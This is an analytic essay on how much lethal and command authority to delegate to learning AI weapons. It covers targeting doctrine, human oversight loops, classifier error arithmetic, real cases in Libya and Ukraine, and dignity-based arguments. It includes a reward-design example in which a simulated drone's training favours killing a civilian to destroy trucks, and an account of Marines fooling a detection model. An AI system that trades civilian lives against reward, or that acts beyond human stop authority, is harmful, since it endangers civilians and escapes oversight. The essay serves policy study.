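# How much lethal and command authority should be delegated to learning AI systems

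## What is being delegated, and to what kind of system

Since the first mines, armed forces have used weapons that strike without a human decision at the last moment. Software can now do more of the work of an attack. Programs sort surveillance video, propose targets, match weapons to them and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. People also build software differently now. Many of these programs learned their behaviour from data, so no engineer wrote down the rule by which they tell a tank from a tractor. Governments have discussed weapons of this kind at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, and soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and AI developers argue over how much authority such systems should have. An attack takes the work of many people, and software can take over one part of it while people keep the rest.

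### The targeting cycle

Soldiers call the steps leading to an attack the targeting cycle, or less formally the kill chain. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) divides the version for fleeting targets into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. One such target might be a truck on a farm road some way behind a front line, with a surveillance drone overhead.

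To find the truck, an analyst may notice it on the video, or an image-recognition program may draw a box around it and label it "vehicle". Even with that label, the truck is only an "emerging target", and staff may drop it, keep watching it, pass it to slower planning or add it to the list of things the force must not strike. To fix it, operators turn more sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where, and they estimate how long it will stay exposed. Software can combine the video with an intercepted radio signal and compute the coordinates. Identification is the hard part, because the same model of truck may carry ammunition or a family. Tracking is more mechanical, and programs can do much of it. But if the truck disappears under trees, the crew may have to identify it again, since the truck that comes out may be a different one.

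The decision is made in the step the doctrine calls "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when a force may shoot). They estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a weapon and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve it. A program can estimate the blast, rank the truck against other targets and suggest a nearby drone. A person can review all this and refuse. A commander can also approve strikes in advance and in general terms, for example on any truck of this type within a marked area until dusk.

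In the engagement that follows, a person may fly an armed drone into the truck by hand, a guidance program may take over for the final dive, or the drone may have picked out the truck itself. Under the doctrine, crews keep checking the target's identity during the attack, in case a child climbs down from the cab. Afterwards an analyst or a program compares images to assess the damage, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second strike.

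These steps can run together even when people do all the work. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, and the doctrine allows for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process" after that. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, a payload engineer, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Armies want autonomy partly to need fewer people and partly because jamming cuts the radio link those people depend on.

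The 2018 doctrine is the latest public edition. The Pentagon approved a new one in April 2026 but has not released it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the revision opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the same reporting on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Without the full text, it is hard to say which of the six steps that phrase covers.

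### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. That person therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. In the case of the truck, the commander has approved strikes on trucks like this one, but no one has approved the strike on this particular truck.

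A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, the US military now uses such tools to fuse intelligence, spot and classify objects, compare courses of action, pair weapons with targets, estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards. Many of them run inside a platform called the Maven Smart System. The tools are used in nearly every step of the targeting cycle, but none of these uses makes the software an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

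Retired US Air Force general David Deptula, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, called the difference between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it "the critical distinction". CSIS thinks the usual definitions misplace this distinction because they focus on the drone, while targets are increasingly chosen by the software that commands many drones. CSIS would count that software as a weapon system too. The proposal makes sense for a program that can dispatch a drone on its own. A program remains decision support as long as a person must approve each strike, however cursory the approval, but the same program with the same drones becomes an autonomous weapon if approval is no longer required.

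Military writers sort these arrangements by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine proceeds without a person approving or stopping it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes "fire and forget" missiles as having a human in the loop, because a person picked the target even though the missile then steers itself.

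The loop categories describe how a force uses a weapon, which may differ from what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each target. A change of orders could move the same aircraft from one category to another.

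Weapons are hard to classify when a person can intervene but has hardly any time to do so. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, as out of the loop, on the grounds that no human can monitor and react at their speed. The ICRC describes ship defences of this kind as supervised by people who can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions fit the equipment, but they differ over whether the ability to intervene counts when an engagement lasts seconds. Under the ICRC's definition, the weapon is autonomous either way.

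A similar slippage explains why experts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Under its stricter standard, a drone must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find the target and work out how to strike it. Selecting and engaging targets is a much lower standard. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar transmitters, arguably met it in the early 1990s.

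### Fixed rules, frozen models and learning in use

The Harpy shows that autonomy does not require learning. A pressure mine has one rule, which is to explode when the load exceeds a set weight. A ship's missile defence has a longer rule about speed, range and direction of approach. An engineer can write either rule on paper, and an officer can work out in advance what will set the weapon off. This makes the weapon predictable but not safe, since the mine's rule covers farmers as well as soldiers. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while US policy leaves them outside its directive on autonomy.

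Nobody writes such a rule for a system trained on data. Engineers collect many thousands of images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels as often as possible. Shown our truck, the finished model produces a score, perhaps 0.93 for "military truck", and somebody has to decide what score is high enough to act on. The rule is spread across the parameters, so no one can simply read it. Engineers measure how well the model works by testing it on images kept out of training, and the result applies to conditions like those in the test. Snow, smoke or a new paint scheme may produce a distribution shift, a difference between the training conditions and the real ones that can make the model fail.

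Most weapons described as learning systems have stopped learning by the time they are used. Their makers freeze the model so that the parameters in the field are the ones they tested. They may retrain it on new footage between missions, which produces a new model and a reason to test again. A system that learns in use changes its own parameters after fielding, in response to what it encounters. This is useful against an enemy who changes camouflage or jamming every few weeks, but the weapon that attacks may no longer match the one that passed the test. US policy, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, requires new testing whenever machine learning changes how a system operates, and such testing would hardly be possible for a weapon that changed itself during a single flight.

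The ICRC goes beyond a demand for more testing. It argues that if a weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun, the user cannot foresee where force will fall. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere. The argument depends on whether the user can predict the weapon's effects, and learning is not the only thing that can prevent this. A frozen model can also be too opaque to predict, and the ICRC notes that swarms can show behaviour that emerges only when many machines act together. By the same reasoning, a thoroughly tested frozen model with a narrow task could be predictable enough to avoid this objection.

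Reinforcement learning is another way to train a system, and it needs no labelled right answers. The system, usually in a simulator, takes in a situation, tries an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward over a whole run, commonly written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward after the first action and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose designers give a simulated drone 10 points for each enemy truck it destroys and subtract 50 for each civilian car. If six enemy trucks surround one civilian car, and the drone can only destroy all seven vehicles or fly home, then, ignoring γ, attacking earns 60 minus 50, or 10 points, while flying home earns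 none. Training will favour the attack. The designers may have meant that the drone must never hit civilians, but their reward only subtracts points for doing so, and enough trucks can outweigh that penalty. A system trained by reward need not keep learning in use, since engineers can freeze its parameters as they can with any other model.

### The law, and authority among people

Three duties in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, bear on every step of the cycle. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects or fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target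 and minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The ICRC insists that these duties bind people, who must judge the facts of each case. With an autonomous weapon, they can make that judgement only before they switch it on. The ICRC therefore holds that the attack begins at activation, and that the user must be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. States disagree about what counts as one attack, so this reading is not settled law. The requirement is harder to meet for a civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned than for a warship, which remains a military target. The truck is a lawful target while it carries the soldiers to the front, but may stop being one when they climb out.

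Commanders already delegate decisions they cannot make themselves. They do this through command and control, the arrangements by which they direct forces and authorise the use of force. The Department of Defense's doctrine says that for urgent targets, the power to engage should lie with the command post that has the best information and a direct line to the crews. A general far from the scene knows less and responds more slowly. The general therefore settles as much as possible beforehand, including what counts as an urgent target and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. The doctrine contemplates accepting more of that risk to destroy weapons of mass destruction in a major campaign than in a limited operation. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires similarly recommends that senior commanders give guidance and that subordinates develop targets and have the power to act.

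People also cite speed, proximity and broken communications as reasons for delegating to machines, so the case for autonomy draws on accepted military practice. The analogy is limited because a lieutenant who receives a general's guidance can ask what it was for, notice that the situation no longer fits it, and face a court martial for ignoring the law, while advance approval given to a weapon has to work without these safeguards.

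### Which step, which targets, how long, and who can stop it

Landmines and a ship's missile-defence gun are delegated the same step, which is to select and engage targets without human approval. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but hardly anybody wants to ban the ship's gun. The gun fires at missiles over open water, and only while the crew keeps it switched on. A mine can strike whoever treads on it for years, and the people who laid it may be dead by then. A position on "autonomous weapons" that considers only whether a weapon selects and engages targets by itself therefore leaves out most of the differences between the two.

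The type of target matters because the legal status of some targets can change. According to the ICRC, armed forces now generally use autonomous weapons other than mines against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always with an operator watching. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, are widening that range of targets.

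Time matters because the targets can change after a commander approves an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has selected a specific group of targets, and it is unclear whether single tanks spread across the countryside are still the group that the commander approved. A shorter flight, a smaller search area or a limit on the number of strikes would reduce the problem without any change to the software.

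To stop an attack, a person needs a working link to the weapon, enough time, and an understanding of what it is about to do. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that some systems may have to run at human speed for this reason, which would give up part of the advantage armies want. Jamming is a harder problem because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to turn back, and jamming is one of the main reasons for building drones that can finish an attack alone.

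## How a learning weapon recognises a target, and how it fails

A drone that has lost its radio link must find its target using only what it carries, usually a camera, a small computer and a trained model. The computer repeats the same few steps on every frame of video, and a mistake in an early step carries through to all the later ones.

### From camera to impact

The camera records each frame as a grid of numbers that represent colour and brightness, or heat if the camera is thermal. A tank that is easy to recognise from a hundred metres may be a smudge a few pixels long from two kilometres, and later processing cannot recover detail that the sensor did not record.

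Next, the model detects objects by drawing a box around each part of the frame that probably contains one. Several boxes often land on the same tank, so another routine keeps the best one and discards the overlaps. The program then works only with the remaining boxes, so if the model draws no box around a child standing beside the tank, the child plays no part in any later step.

To classify what is in a box, the model computes a raw number for each category on its list. A common formula turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The score for a category with raw number z is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the categories. For example, raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0.5 for "tractor" give scores of about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03. Because the scores must add up to 1, the model will divide the full score among these three categories even when the object is a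 combine harvester, which is not on the list, and it may assign most of the score to "tank". Designers can add a category for "none of these", but then they need training examples of everything else a drone might fly over.

A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the object is a tank only if engineers have calibrated the model, which means checking that about 93% of the objects with that score really were tanks. Even then, it holds only where the mix of objects resembles the mix they checked.

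Somebody then chooses a threshold, say 0.9, and the program treats every box that scores above it as a target. Designers often require the score to stay high over several frames, which filters out momentary glitches but not a harvester that looks like a tank in every frame.

Before it attacks, the program may also check that the object is inside a permitted area and that the permitted time has not run out. It then follows the box from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep the box in the centre of the picture until impact. Engineers call this terminal guidance. The steering can be identical whether a pilot or the program picked the box, but the drone is an autonomous weapon only if the program picked it.

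### Why a tank is easier than a combatant

"Tank" describes how something looks. Tanks have tracks, a turret and a long gun. Hardly any civilians own one, and a tank is a lawful target in nearly all circumstances, so a model that labels one correctly has usually identified a lawful target. "Enemy tank" is harder to recognise. Russia and Ukraine both field Soviet-designed T-72s, and the difference between them may be a painted mark or which side of the river they are on. The crew may also have abandoned the tank, or be climbing out with their hands up.

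"Combatant" is a legal status. In a war between states it covers, roughly, members of the armed forces other than medics and chaplains. A camera records only a person's appearance, which does not reliably show that status. Shepherds and policemen carry rifles, medics wear uniforms, and in many wars the fighters wear none. Engineers can train a model to find "armed persons", and it may do this very well, but somebody has then decided to treat armed persons as lawful targets. The model's test results cannot reveal errors in that decision, because the test only checks whether the person was armed.

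The law also protects some people who were lawful targets a minute earlier. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Raised hands fill only a few pixels in an image taken from the air. A soldier lying still may be dead, unconscious, hiding or aiming, and the last three look much the same in a thermal image. Whether an attack is lawful may depend on something that happened before the drone arrived, such as a radio message in which the unit offered to surrender.

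Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man burying a mine in a road is a lawful target while he does it, but generally stops being one once he has gone home, though he looks the same. Whether an act counts as taking a direct part depends on what harm it is likely to cause, how directly, and which side it supports. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC contrasts a civilian driver who delivers ammunition to an active firing position with one who drives it from a factory to a port. Only the first is taking a direct part, though the trucks and their cargo may be identical.

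The Protocol adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, but it gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. Whoever sets the weapon's confidence threshold, for example at 0.9, decides that figure.

### How 95% accuracy can mean that most flags are wrong

Suppose sensors observe 10,000 people or vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets. A recognition system flags 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag 95 lawful targets and 198 of the 9,900 others, so about 32% of its 293 flags would be correct.

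Most flags are wrong, even though both error rates seem low. Everyone else outnumbers the lawful targets 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of everyone else produces more flags than catching a large share of the targets. If p is the share of targets in the whole group (the base rate), s the share of targets caught and f the share of others wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

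The first four rows of the table vary the threshold, and the last three vary the base rate. The error rates at the other thresholds are made up, but a real system would show the same trade-off.

| Setting | Lawful targets among 10,000 | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 100 | 99% | 10% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
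| Original example | 100 | 95% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| High threshold | 100 | 70% | 0.2% | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Very high threshold | 100 | 40% | 0.02% | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Original threshold, half are targets | 5,000 | 95% | 2% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| Original threshold, a tenth are targets | 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| Original threshold, one in a thousand | 10 | 95% | 2% | 9 or 10 | 200 | 5% |

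A higher threshold makes the system's flags more accurate, but it also makes the system miss more targets. At the very high setting it misses 60 of the 100, and some of those may be about to fire on somebody. A commander whose troops are under attack has a reason to lower the threshold at a time when nobody has much time to check the flags. A higher threshold also doesn't remove every kind of error. If the model gives a harvester a score of 0.99, the system will flag it as a tank at any threshold low enough to still flag real tanks.

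The base rate, the share of what the weapon sees that is a lawful target, matters just as much. It depends on where the weapon is used, so engineers can't build it into the weapon. If half of what the weapon sees is a lawful target, 98% of the targets it identifies will be correct. If only one in a thousand is, the same software will be correct 5% of the time. A commander who confines the weapon to a trench line that civilians left months ago may therefore improve its accuracy more than a year of engineering would. But the commander has to know that the civilians really have left, and the restriction does not protect a soldier in the trench who wants to surrender.

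The confidence score is also too high when the base rate of targets is lower in the field than in the test set. Suppose a model was calibrated on a test set in which half the objects were tanks, so that a score of 0.93 meant odds of about 13 to 1 that the object was a tank. In the field, only 1 object in 100 is a tank, so the odds before classification are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The odds after classification fall by the same factor of 99, to about 0.13 to 1, so an object that still scores 0.93 has only a 12% probability of being a tank.

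When the software only advises, a person reviews what it flags and may catch some of the mistakes. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever it flags, including anything it flags by mistake, until it runs out of munitions.

### When the world differs from the test

All of these percentages come from tests, and distribution shift can make them wrong in several ways. Snow changes how the pictures look. A front line that moves into a town changes the base rate of targets, although each picture looks as it did before. When an army starts to requisition bakery vans, the correct label for those vans changes, even though they may look the same.

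The fullest technical account of these failures in weapons is *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues at Harvard and the US Army War College. They cover weapons and advisory systems that cannot work without machine learning, and leave out the radar-seeking Harpy because its simple tracking behaves predictably. The fault they stress most is brittleness, a rapid fall in performance outside the training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant.

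They also describe how careful testing can make brittleness worse. Say a developer trains a model on pictures from forests, deserts and jungles, but can only hold field trials in northern Europe. After each trial, the engineers adjust the model and keep the changes that raise its score. Over many rounds, the model adapts to European fields and hedges, and it may lose some of what it learned about jungles. The trials don't reveal the loss because none takes place in a jungle. The failure may be hard to see in combat too, since engineers can only partly trace why the model gave a particular answer.

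Simmons-Edler and colleagues call such risks structural and already visible in deployed systems, but their evidence is weaker than their argument. Their example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert is hypothetical, and the works they cite for it are a study of drivers faced with a tampered stop sign and an essay on AI errors in general. Brittleness is very well documented in civilian AI, and there is no obvious reason why weapons would be different, but the paper gives no combat case with a known error rate.

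An enemy has good reason to cause distribution shift deliberately. Armies have used inflatable tanks and camouflage nets to fool human observers for a century, and a model can be fooled in new ways because it may rely on features that no person would use. Paul Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes eight US Marines who spent days helping to train a detection system to recognise people and then tried to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and it failed to detect Marines who moved or looked different. Engineers could add somersaults to the training data, but an enemy would then find another way to avoid detection.

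A plywood decoy that draws in a drone costs the attacker some money. Soldiers who disguise themselves as farmers create a worse problem, because if the attacker retrains the model to catch them, it will also flag more real farmers as targets.

### Why a test says little about a weapon that learns in use

Even with a frozen model, establishing a low error rate takes many tests. If a system wrongly flags a share f of harmless objects, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a mistake is (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−fn), which drops below 5% once fn exceeds 3. To be reasonably sure that the wrong-flag rate is under 0.1%, testers therefore need about 3,000 harmless objects in a row with no error. For the 0.02% in the table, they need about 15,000. The result applies only to the model and conditions tested.

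A retrained model has its own error rate. US policy calls for fresh testing, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define how large an update requires revalidation, or how often anyone should re-examine a model that keeps learning. If a weapon adjusts itself in flight, nobody can re-examine it before it attacks.

It is also unclear what such a weapon would learn from. People label the training pictures in the laboratory, but no one labels what the weapon sees over a battlefield. The program might treat its own confident answers as correct, and the harvester that scored 0.93 would then become a training example of a tank. It might instead learn from the results of its attacks, but an explosion looks much the same whatever was inside the vehicle, and the program gets no result for the objects it let pass. An enemy who knew that the weapon was learning could also mistrain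 it by driving decoys past it for a week.

Designers can reduce the problem by freezing the part that recognises targets and letting only navigation or resistance to jamming adapt. The weapon then can't adapt its target recognition to new camouflage. The Geneva negotiating text has a separate clause on real-time machine learning.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want shared standards for all such systems, including benchmarks for behaviour, minimum performance when conditions change, and a record of failures discovered only after fielding. A standing international forum would revise the standards, and each government would test its own weapons so that none had to disclose secrets. The researchers put measured performance ahead of the ability to explain a model's answers, and they see no need for one fixed rule on human approval of every low-level decision. Such standards would be much better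 than none, but membership would be voluntary, each state would judge its own weapons, and benchmarks can only sample conditions that somebody thought of in advance.

### What weapons have done in Libya and Ukraine

Nobody has yet shown publicly that a learning weapon picked out a particular person and killed them. Some people claim it has happened, and in one well-documented case a drone apparently selected an object and people died.

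Most drones that newspapers call AI drones use machine vision only to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, notes that forces have so far used machine vision at scale only in this last stage of an attack. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, reports that a computer the size of a credit card can hold a drone on course towards a moving object after jamming has cut the link. This computer is comparable to a Raspberry Pi. A more expensive module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify objects. We can therefore infer from the equipment on board what a drone might be able to do, but not who chose the target in a given attack.

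Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as a drone that identifies targets independently, but in the same sentence they write only that it "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. A video of a Lancet diving into a howitzer doesn't show whether the drone identified the target itself.

The best-known claim that autonomous weapons have been used in combat comes from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that in 2020 forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel wrote that the users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. But it listed several kinds of weapon together and did not identify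 any strike in which a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person, though many newspapers took the report as describing the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, has said that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the order. The public record does not show whether the drones were operating autonomously or under an operator's control, which matters a great deal because soldiers may lawfully be attacked while retreating but not while surrendering.

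In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made a much more explicit claim, reported in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). He described a single trial in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. He said pilots later flew other drones over the place and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

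The person who inferred these deaths sells drones, and he based the inference on bodies seen afterwards, on a front where soldiers die from many other causes. He may still be right. The mode he described would need little ability to recognise targets, because it relies on nearly everyone in the area being an enemy soldier. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same account said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

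The evidence is better for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which also draws on The New York Times, operators sent a Molniya drone towards a chosen petrol station, and the drone was to select its own target on the final stretch. The drone's model had reportedly been trained by its makers to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

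Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, and Meduza reports that none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone without an antenna could simply be flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence that it was choosing among objects comes from the computer, a Jetson Orin that the Russians had left unencrypted. Ukrainian experts say its code showed which kinds of object the model had learned to recognise and attack. Reporters photographed the modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the published article.

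The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, needs some care. People had chosen the city petrol station for the drone's route and put propane tanks on its target list. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, but the target it selected was a gas tank, so the three deaths are no evidence about how well software can tell a civilian from a soldier. The steering failed, but the model may have recognised propane tanks perfectly.

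Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are running their own tests in Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that the remaining step, letting a drone attack without an operator confirming the target, requires no new hardware or software. They say Russia would want to take this step because, without a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can attack only fixed places with known coordinates, whereas a drone that recognises targets can hunt moving vehicles far behind the front. Even an error rate of 25%, they write, would not matter much to the attacker, because the drones are cheap and numerous. That is plausible if an error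 means that a drone misses, but if the 25% rate applied both to lawful targets and to everyone else, the system in the worked example would catch 75 of the 100 lawful targets and flag 2,475 other people and vehicles.

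## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person?

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons never made errors. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised them in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if such weapons obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

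We can test the objection that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself by imagining a weapon that kills only enemy soldiers whom a human soldier could lawfully have shot. Whether real machines would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do is a separate dispute.

The meaning of "decide" also matters. The drones described so far dive when a score passes a threshold inside a permitted area. One could call that the machine's decision, or say that the people who set the threshold and launched the drone had already decided. Much of the disagreement is about which description is right.

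### The argument from dignity

Heyns (2017) starts from the right to life, which in international law is a right against "arbitrary" killing. He adds a premise from the philosopher Peter Asaro, that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has deliberated about it. On this view, soldiers have no power to kill without deliberating, and they cannot delegate a power they do not have. A weapon that kills with no human deliberation therefore kills arbitrarily, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person. Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism" and quotes Asaro's conclusion that "we cannot accept an automated system" deciding to take a human life. Kahn sees much in favour of the position but develops a different one.

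Heyns's legal argument rests on a moral one. Dignity entitles each person to be considered as a separate and irreplaceable individual, even an enemy soldier whom the law allows others to kill. But the programmer who writes the targeting software, or the officer who switches it on, is deciding about hypothetical people. Heyns compares this with the mandatory death penalty, which human rights lawyers widely condemn because a legislature rules in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider the individual defendant. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court objected partly because doing so would violate the dignity of those on board, however many people on the ground it might save.

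Heyns also argues that autonomous weapons remove the possibility of mercy. A soldier who may lawfully kill can still choose not to. In December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Heyns describes two barriers to killing in war. The attack must be legal, and a human being must also think it warranted in that case. Autonomous weapons remove the second barrier, so their victims cannot even hope to appeal to the attacker's humanity. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

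The obvious reply is that many accepted weapons also kill without anyone considering the individual victim. An artillery shell kills whoever is standing near the map reference, and the gun crew never sees them. Nobody weighs the victim's life when a landmine goes off either. Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept the comparison with mines, as Heyns did in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, where he gave this kind of concern as one of the reasons for the ban on landmines. Artillery is a harder case for them, because hardly anyone thinks that every barrage violates the dignity of the soldiers under it.

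Heyns requires deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not for every release of force. An officer who orders a barrage has thought about it, but an officer may also have thought about the trench line to which an autonomous drone is flying. Heyns allows for cases like this. He imagines a weapon that enters a building, finds one enemy commander whom a person has already identified, and kills only him, where a bomb would have killed the civilians inside as well. He thinks people could have meaningful control over that attack. He even thinks it might be enough for people to do the original programming and have a real opportunity to override the machine. The "fully autonomous" weapons he condemns are therefore a narrower class than autonomous weapons in general. In effect, he demands that somebody make a sufficiently specific decision, which a machine may then carry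 out.

Another reply is that dignity depends much more on why someone is killed than on what kills them. A militiaman who looks a villager in the face and shoots her because of her religion violates her dignity about as completely as anyone can. It is hard to believe that a machine does something worse when it kills a soldier who is about to shell a villager's house.

The legal analogies are also weaker than they look. A mandatory death sentence is unjust because it ignores facts about the defendant that ought to count, such as his age or what drove him to the crime. In war, as Heyns himself notes, commanders may target people by category, and no one asks whether a particular conscript is a decent man who wants to go home. Human commanders mostly don't give the individual consideration that a machine would fail to give. The German ruling concerned innocent passengers, and the same court held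 that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they were responsible for the danger they had created.

Sharkey (2018) concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons and technologies compromise it too. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead advises campaigners to put dignity first. That makes some sense as a strategy, since objections about poor target recognition weaken as models improve. Of the considerations Heyns offers, mercy most clearly distinguishes a machine from a conscript, who can decide not to shoot. The distinction is less clear for artillery, since nobody can call back a shell once it has been fired.

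### The argument that killing requires moral reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser consider the killer's motives instead of the victim's standing. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When an army drawn mostly from that group invades his country, he enlists and kills many of the invaders. His country's cause is just, and he never breaks a rule of war. Most people would still think it better to send somebody else, even if the same invaders died. A machine has no hatred, so the philosophers compare it to a sociopath who kills lawfully but is unmoved by any moral reason for or against killing.

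Their argument runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to send a killer who does not act for moral reasons when one could send a killer who does.
2. To act for a moral reason, one needs certain states of mind. On one theory these are a belief and a desire. On another, one must be able to take a fact, such as a child standing nearby, as counting against firing.
3. Machines have no such states of mind.
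4. So there is something wrong with sending a machine to kill, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would have picked.

They also argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. But that is a prediction that machines will make mistakes, so it is not an objection to a weapon that makes no mistakes.

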